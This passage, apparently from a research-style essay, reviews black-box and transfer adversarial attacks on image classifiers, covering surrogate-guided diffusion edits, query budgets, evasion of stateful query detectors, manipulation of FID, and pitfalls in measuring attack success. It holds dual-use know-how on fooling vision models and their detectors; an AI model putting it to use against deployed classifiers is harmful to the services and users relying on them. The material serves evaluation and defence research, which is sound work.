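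The generator can also counteract the attack. In a toy example with two-dimensional points in three classes, the score-based attack fooled the target in only 10% of runs, compared with 29% for a transfer attack. The score-based attack had just eight queries per step, and each denoising step pulled the point back towards its original class. Also steering the diffusion model towards the class the target ranks second raised success in the toy example to 100%. On the ImageNet classifiers, this cut accuracy from 12.1% to 7.9% with five more queries per image, but raised FID to 63.0. Stronger steering cut accuracy to 6.1% and raised FID to 67.4. Because the steering can add features of the wrong class, some of the extra successes may be images that no longer match their true label.

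Adversarial training gave the targets little protection. On four adversarially trained classifiers, the unguided attack reduced accuracy to 9.6%, compared with 16.5% for APA-GC. The target's scores reflect how a defence has changed it, which a surrogate may predict poorly.

### Why LatentHSJA's images reverted

The same paper adapted LatentHSJA to the diffusion model's latent and tested it on ResNet-50. After 7,200 queries, the classifier labelled 45.2% of the images correctly. Latent-ZOsignSGD reduced accuracy to 10.3% with 720 queries.

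LatentHSJA is guaranteed to succeed, yet some of its attacks fail. According to the paper, its images lie on the decision boundary, and many return to the original class once saved with 8-bit colour. Saving rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels, a change of at most half a level. On a scale from 0 to 1, this typically moves an image of this size by about 0.001 in any particular direction, which is enough to cross the boundary if it is closer than that. Rounding is then about as likely to push the image back as further into the wrong class, so an accuracy near one half isn't surprising.

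More queries made the problem worse. Accuracy was 37.9% after 360 queries and rose as the search moved the images closer to the originals, while FID improved from 67.5 to 60.9. Wang and Cullina's results may show a milder form of this effect, since HopSkipJump's saved images fooled ResNet-50, the classifier it had queried, only 92% of the time.

An attacker could largely avoid this by rounding each candidate before querying. Many real services accept only ordinary image files, so their labels would already reflect the rounding. The gap between 45.2% and 10.3% is therefore partly due to how the experiment handled the images, and it overstates the disadvantage of having only labels.

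### Hybrids: a surrogate's suggestion and the target's correction

A surrogate can greatly reduce the number of queries a search needs. Suya and colleagues showed this with Square Attack, which changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that move the target's scores toward the attacker's goal. Square Attack alone needed an average of 2,317 queries per image. When they first generated candidate images on four surrogates and ran Square Attack only on those that failed to transfer, the average fell to 117. Both methods had a 100% success rate.

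That average probably combines two very different groups of images. It would result if 95% worked on the first query and the other 5% still needed 2,317 each. Starting from a surrogate therefore helps most when transfer is already likely.

A surrogate can also suggest directions for the finite-difference estimate. In a latent of 3,136 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.018 with the target's gradient. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.14 would be a much better direction to test, and the target's scores show whether to follow or reverse it. ODS-RGF, an attack that takes its directions from surrogates, needed 1,242 queries in the same experiment and succeeded on 97.7% of images.

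This correction should be especially useful when the surrogate is as poorly matched as InceptionV3. In the earlier example, InceptionV3 favoured an edit that turned the knot at Anna's collar into a strap. A score query would show that the target's probability for her had barely moved, and the attacker could discard the edit.

Other hybrids use the target's responses to improve the surrogate. Against the celebrity classifier, an attacker could give InceptionV3 307 new outputs and train them on the labels that the target assigns to portraits. This would remove the mismatch in labels, and the attacker could reuse the surrogate for every later image. However, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's. Copying a classifier without such data can take many queries. Suya and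 colleagues cite a method that uses at least four million for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

Preparing an attack on surrogates doesn't always make it effective against the target. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tested MCGAttack, which trains a perturbation generator on surrogates and then adapts it to the target's scores. With at most 100 queries per image, it succeeded on 82.6% of images against ResNet-50 but only 23.8% against the transformer Swin. The preparation took about 19 hours.

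Their own attack uses no surrogate. A language model proposes changes to the background, the weather, or the object's colour and material, and an image editor makes them. The attack uses the target's scores to choose which changes to develop further or combine. The language model also checks that the main object is still the same. This attack succeeded on 94.1% of images against ResNet-50 and 89.3% against Swin. Successful attacks on ResNet-50 took 9.1 queries on average. Counting each failure as the full 100 queries would raise the average to about 14.5, still far below the hundreds needed to estimate a gradient. Such large edits give the attacker more ways to change the label with each query, but the result can differ much more from the original photograph.

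### When queries are scarce or conspicuous

The price of queries rarely rules out an attack on a single image. Na and colleagues put the cost of a query to the commercial service Clarifai at $0.001 in 2022, so 720 queries would cost 72 cents and LatentHSJA's 20,000 would cost $20. With Clarifai's permission, they attacked its celebrity-recognition model, which can identify more than 10,000 faces, using five pairs of photographs. After about 20,000 queries per pair, the average LPIPS was 0.125, compared with 0.049 on their own classifier. Attacking thousands of images this way would be expensive, and a limit on daily queries could make it impractically slow.

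Repeated queries can also expose the attacker. A stateful defence records past queries and looks for long runs of near-identical images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* develops this approach by using both image similarity and changes in the returned scores over time. Attackers can adapt, however, and *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), which cites a defence against query attacks called Blacklight, also cites later work arguing that stateful defences are not yet secure. An attack that needs only about ten visibly different edits would presumably be harder to detect than one that sends 720 near-copies.

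Sometimes the attacker can't query the target at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that has to pass a victim's scanner, where the attacker can send a file but never sees the scanner's verdict. An image filter inside a private organisation could present the same problem. Pure transfer is then one of the few options left, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that it isn't guaranteed to succeed. An attacker with only a handful of queries can't estimate a gradient, but can test images made with several different surrogates and submit one that works.

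## What a success on an unseen classifier shows

Wang and colleagues tested whether their attacked faces also fooled classifiers not used in the attack. They gave 500 images from each method to a ResNet-101, an MNASNet and a DenseNet-121, presumably trained on the same 307 celebrities as the ResNet-18. The faces made with InceptionV3's guidance fooled these classifiers more often than those from any other method, including the white-box attack.

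This was a pure transfer test, because the attacks used no gradients or labels from the new classifiers. ResNet-18 still had some influence on the InceptionV3-guided faces, since its label determined when each attack stopped.

The ranking is surprising because ResNet-18 was also a surrogate for the new classifiers and, unlike InceptionV3, had learned the same faces and names as they had. Wang and colleagues' more plausible explanation, given on their conference poster, is that white-box attacks tend to overfit to the target. The white-box attack stops as soon as ResNet-18's label changes, and a small edit fitted to one network's boundary may not cross another's. The researchers also say they expected the black-box attack to do best because it doesn't need exact information from the target, but none of the attacks had any information about the three new classifiers.

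Another, simpler explanation is that the InceptionV3-guided faces were much more distorted, and a badly distorted face is hard for any classifier to recognise.

### Shared weakness, damage or a different face

Suppose DenseNet-121 labels Anna's attacked portrait "Beth". DenseNet-121 may share a weakness with the classifier that guided the attack, such as relying too heavily on a shadow beside the nose. The edit may instead have damaged the picture so much that little of Anna's face remains. Or the face may now look like Beth's, so that "Beth" is a reasonable answer.

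The error shows that the surrogate was a good stand-in for DenseNet-121 only if it comes from a weakness the two models share. Damage to the image could cause the same error with almost any surrogate, or with none. If the face looks like Beth's, the image isn't adversarial, because a person would give the same answer as the classifier.

*SCOOTER* makes similar distinctions in its definition, which requires the classifier to label the original correctly and the altered image wrongly. People must also give both images the same label and find the altered one about as authentic as ordinary images. Most attack papers measure only the classifier's error. Suya and colleagues note that the black-box evaluations they surveyed assume that the true label stays the same. That assumption is reasonable when each pixel changes by a few brightness levels, but much less so when a diffusion model redraws a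 face.

### Comparing guided edits with unguided ones

The way to test for damage is to make edits of the same size without guidance from a classifier. Liu and colleagues did this for pixel attacks by adding random noise to the 100 photographs from their transfer experiments, all of which their five classifiers had labelled correctly. The noise changed the images by about 23.6 brightness levels (as a root mean square), slightly more than the 22.5 levels of the attack guided by VGG-16.

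| Classifier | Accuracy after the VGG-16-guided attack | Accuracy after random noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 22% | 83% |
| ResNet-101 | 17% | 86% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% | 78% |
| GoogLeNet | 5% | 67% |

Noise caused between a sixth and a third as many errors as the attack, so most of the transfer came from the direction of the changes rather than their size. GoogLeNet was the most sensitive to noise, which shows why each target needs its own control.

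*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) argues the opposite, that transferability essentially reflects the perturbation's severity. Severity clearly matters, since Liu and colleagues' attacks barely transferred when the changes were very small. But their noise experiment shows that severity alone isn't enough to make an attack transfer.

Wrong labels can also show whether adversarial changes do more than degrade a picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested this by altering images to make networks favour one particular class, then briefly showing people each image and offering two labels, both wrong. If the changes only degraded the images, people would be equally likely to pick either label. They picked the attack's intended class more often than chance, although the effect was significant only when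 they answered quickly.

Liu and colleagues found that when two networks both mislabelled an image made with VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, depending on the pair. With 999 wrong labels available, random guessing would produce far less agreement. The result isn't conclusive, because damaged images may also push different networks towards the same few labels. Measuring the agreement rate on noisy images would show how much of this agreement is due to damage.

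For the celebrity faces, a better control than random noise would change the diffusion model's weights in random directions until each face was as far from the original, by LPIPS, as its InceptionV3-guided version. Random noise would be a poor control because the attack redraws the face instead of adding noise. If the guided faces fooled DenseNet-121 70% of the time and the unguided ones 65%, InceptionV3's guidance would have contributed very little. If the unguided ones fooled it only 15% of the time, damage to the image alone would be a poor explanation for the guided faces' success.

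However, equal LPIPS distances don't guarantee equal damage. The attack's loss keeps LPIPS low, so the attack may find changes that look worse to people than other changes with the same LPIPS distance. Matching the faces on human ratings as well would be sensible.

A second comparison would test the overfitting explanation by letting the white-box attack continue past its first success until its faces were as distorted as the InceptionV3-guided ones. If these faces transferred at least as well, the original ranking would mostly reflect the size of the edits. This seems the more likely result, because ResNet-18 has much more in common with the new classifiers than InceptionV3 does. Wang and colleagues ran neither comparison, so their test doesn't show that InceptionV3 is a good surrogate for a face recogniser.

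### Why FID can't settle the question

The FID scores fit the distortion explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the black-box attack deliberately changes the outputs of InceptionV3, the network whose features FID compares. Several studies show that such changes can raise FID, but it is an inference, not a measured result, that they did so for these faces.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, attacked FID directly. For each ImageNet photograph they searched for a small change that moved InceptionV3's features as far as possible from their original values:

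$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} \lVert f(x) - f(x+\delta) \rVert_2$$

Here $f$ gives the features and $\epsilon$ is the limit on each colour value. With a limit of about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255, the FID between the original and altered photographs was 3,013. With a limit of about 2.6 levels, it was 7,929, although the two sets looked the same. The researchers also started from random noise and moved its features towards those of real photographs. The resulting images still looked like noise, but their FID was 1.05, which would normally indicate near-perfect pictures.

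Wang and colleagues' attack is less direct. It targets the outputs one layer after these features, works through a diffusion model, and takes only about a dozen rounds. Still, the FID scores of the white-box and black-box faces differ by about 60 points, a tiny fraction of the difference that invisible changes can produce.

Zheng (2023) also argues in *Latent Magic* that an attack on the Inception model attacks the feature extractor that FID uses, so FID no longer measures how different the images look. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) reports a related effect. Its Fréchet distance, computed separately for each class, was higher for attacked images, which the paper attributes to the attack's effect on the classifier's features.

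FID is also sensitive to preprocessing and sample size on small adversarial sets, as *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) warns. FID normally uses 2,048 features, whose covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and Wang and colleagues had to estimate it from 500 faces. This small sample is the main reason two groups of untouched photographs scored 30.67 instead of close to zero. The Kernel Inception Distance largely avoids this problem, and the same two groups scored 0.000 on it, but it also depends on InceptionV3.

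Alfarra and colleagues made the score harder to manipulate with small pixel changes by extracting features with an adversarially trained network instead of the standard Inception network. Rescoring the celebrity faces this way would take little work.

The best evidence of damage is that Wang and colleagues themselves describe the black-box faces as unrealistic and unlike the originals. This description doesn't depend on InceptionV3, and researchers have little reason to exaggerate the flaws of their own method. However, a face can look unrealistic and still be recognisable, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often people could identify the person. Damage could well have caused the errors, but their description doesn't show that it did.

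### What people notice

*SCOOTER* reports a study of how people see such images, in which 346 participants each rated 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers would count an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of altered and ordinary photographs differed by no more than 0.2. They used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the averages are close, whereas an ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference simply because the study is too small.

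All the attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They included Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts, cAdv (which recolours parts of a picture with a colourisation network) and AdvPP, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik's method, which fine-tunes a diffusion model on the photograph.

| Attack | Success rate on the target | Altered pictures | Ordinary pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
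| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Colour shifts | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

None of the attacks came close to a difference of 0.2. The least noticeable one, AdvPP, was also the least successful. It also made people less sure about the ordinary photographs, whose average rating fell to 0.59.

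Two other studies had more favourable results. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), the paper that introduced cAdv, people saw an altered picture and its original together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose cAdv's version 47.6% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people accepted 57% of DiffAttack's pictures as originals, compared with 91.5% of untouched photographs.

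*SCOOTER*'s method partly explains the contrast. Adversarial training makes the target harder to fool, so the attacks probably had to make larger changes. Participants also had unlimited time, and to qualify they had to spot the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Casual viewers would surely notice less. The eight-person study is too small to be strong evidence either way.

Participants rated only whether a picture looked altered, so the ratings don't show whether they still recognised the object. A picture can look altered and still be recognisable. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three people labelled each of 4,800 GAN-generated pictures, mostly of scenes such as rooms and buildings. The majority label matched the intended class for 99.7% of pictures with altered fine detail and 98.7% of those with altered style. In a separate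 test, people judged only 74.3% and 70.8% of them, respectively, to be real photographs. A few of the pictures with altered style were unrecognisable.

Sometimes the classifier's "wrong" label is defensible. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) attacked a ResNet-101 and asked people whether they agreed with its new labels, and they agreed with 22%. ImageNet photographs often show several things, and an attack can succeed by moving the classifier from one of them to another. But it's easy to agree with a suggested label, so the true share of defensible labels may be lower.

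Qiu and colleagues showed people an original face and an edited one for two seconds and asked which looked more reasonable. Participants chose the edited face 39% of the time, compared with 30% for faces altered by a pixel attack. But a face can look reasonable and still belong to someone else, so a better test for Anna's portrait would show people the attacked face beside another photograph of Anna and one of Beth, and ask which of the two women it shows.

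*SCOOTER* also provides some evidence that visible damage doesn't explain transfer. Across four further classifiers, how obviously altered a picture looked had almost no correlation with how many of the classifiers it fooled. An obvious change, such as making a frog blue, can leave most of the evidence of the class in place.

Automatic measures agreed poorly with these ratings, even when they didn't use InceptionV3. A Fréchet distance based on DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels, ranked NCF best and AdvPP worst, almost the reverse of people's judgements. Set size probably explains part of this, because small sets tend to score worse and the comparison included only successful attacks, about 2,700 pictures for NCF and about 240 for AdvPP. TOPIQ, which compares each altered picture with its original, agreed best with people, but its correlation with their ratings rarely exceeded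 0.3.

### What JPEG compression reveals

Wang and colleagues' test with ordinary image processing also helps to separate the explanations. JPEG compression raised ResNet-18's accuracy on the black-box faces from 0% to 32.8%. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls this a destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that a classifier no longer misclassifies after a transformation.

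Compression discards fine detail and can't restore a feature that an edit has removed. If ResNet-18 recognises Anna again after compression, enough of her face must have survived the attack. For about a third of the faces, neither severe damage nor a change of identity explains the error well. The cause was probably some detail to which ResNet-18 was unusually sensitive.

The other two-thirds are harder to interpret. An error that survives compression could come from a broad weakness, from damage or from a face that now looks like someone else. The test used only ResNet-18. Running the same faces through DenseNet-121 would show whether the faces whose errors survive compression also transfer better. In the 2018 paper, images made to withstand random noise also withstood rotation, blur and compression better than ordinary adversarial images, so images that are robust in one way may well be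 robust in others.

### Which images to count

A transfer rate also depends on whether it counts images that failed to fool the surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) leaves them out, while *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, includes them.

The transfer rates in Wang and colleagues' test could depend on whether they are calculated over all images or only those that fooled the first classifier. Joshi and colleagues' attribute-editing attack fooled ResNet-18 on only 359 of 500 faces (71.8%). If 150 of those 359 also fooled DenseNet-121, the transfer rate would be 42% of the successful images but 30% of all 500. Wang and colleagues don't say whether their test included the failures. Including them would favour the InceptionV3-guided attack, which had almost no failures when it could adjust the diffusion model's weights.

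Counting only images that fooled the surrogate can also make a weak attack look better than it is. A weak attack mostly succeeds on photographs that were already close to being misclassified, and other networks are probably close to misclassifying many of the same photographs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the single-step attack had the highest transfer rate by this measure, and this selection could explain part of its advantage.

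A hypothetical example shows how a reported success rate can shrink. Suppose an attack produces 500 images from photographs that the target labels correctly, and the target mislabels 300 of them, a success rate of 60%. The researchers then pass each original photograph through the diffusion model without attacking it. For 60 of the 300 successes, the target also mislabels this unattacked version, so the generator alone is enough to cause those errors. Human reviewers then find that another 40 of the 300 attacked images no longer show the original class. Removing both groups leaves 200 successes, or 40%.

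| Images | Number | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the target | 300 | 60% |
| Also fail when rebuilt without an attack | 60 | 12% |
| No longer show the original class | 40 | 8% |
| Remaining successes | 200 | 40% |

Zheng's evaluation makes the correction for rebuilding but not the one for a changed class. It measures the fall in accuracy relative to accuracy on the rebuilt images:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{rebuilt}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{rebuilt}}}$$

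If the classifier mislabels only those 60 images when they are rebuilt, its accuracy is 88% on the rebuilt images and 40% on the attacked ones. Dividing the drop by the accuracy on rebuilt images gives 0.48/0.88, or about 55%. All three figures (60%, 55% and 40%) come from the same 500 images.

Some of the 200 remaining successes may still be due to damage. Suppose unguided edits of the same size also make the target mislabel 50 of these photographs. That would leave 150 successes, or 30%, that can't be explained by the generator, a changed class or the size of the edit. Random edits vary, so researchers would need to repeat this control several times for each photograph.

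### What a failed transfer attack shows

If images made on other networks rarely fool a classifier, that is only weak evidence that it is robust. In an extreme case from Liu and colleagues' results, images made on ResNet-101, with changes of about 1.2 brightness levels, failed to fool GoogLeNet in all 100 attempts. An attack of about the same size that used GoogLeNet's own gradient fooled it every time.

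Training against attacks doesn't remove the gap between transferred and direct attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) includes tests of an adversarially trained InceptionV3 with a randomised single-step attack. The classifier's error rate was between 30% and 34% when the images came from four other networks, and 65% when they were made with its own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a defence could stop transferred images while the classifier remains vulnerable to direct attacks. Such a defence would be useful against an attacker with no access to the classifier, but it would offer little protection if the parameters leaked or the attacker could send enough queries.

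The choice of surrogate can also make a target look much safer than it is. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested 12 attack methods on 18 classifiers and counted only images that had fooled the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the nine methods they tried fooled the large transformer ViT-L/16 at most 4.8% of the time. When the surrogate was the smaller transformer ViT-B/16, one of those methods fooled ViT-L/16 78.6% of the time.

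The attack method also affects the success rate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a standard iterative attack fooled InceptionV3 12% of the time, while LinBP, which skips some nonlinear steps when it computes the gradient, fooled it 56% of the time. No method was best on every target. Yu and colleagues also found that no single image fooled all 18 classifiers.

Li and colleagues report results for the best and worst surrogates as well as the average. The best surrogate matters most to a defender, because a real attacker may happen to choose it. They also recommend testing each classifier with its usual resizing and cropping. Leaving out these steps lowered average accuracy under a simple attack from 87.8% to 86.2%, which made the attack look slightly more effective than it was.

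A failed attack guided by InceptionV3 is especially weak evidence that a face recogniser is robust. When Wang and colleagues adjusted only the latent, these attacks failed on about 41% of faces, while white-box attacks succeeded on every face.

A defender has the parameters and can run the white-box attack directly, but on the gender classifier this attack succeeded less often than the one guided by InceptionV3. Severe distortion may account for some of the difference, but a defender should still try surrogates and query-based attacks before concluding that the classifier is robust.
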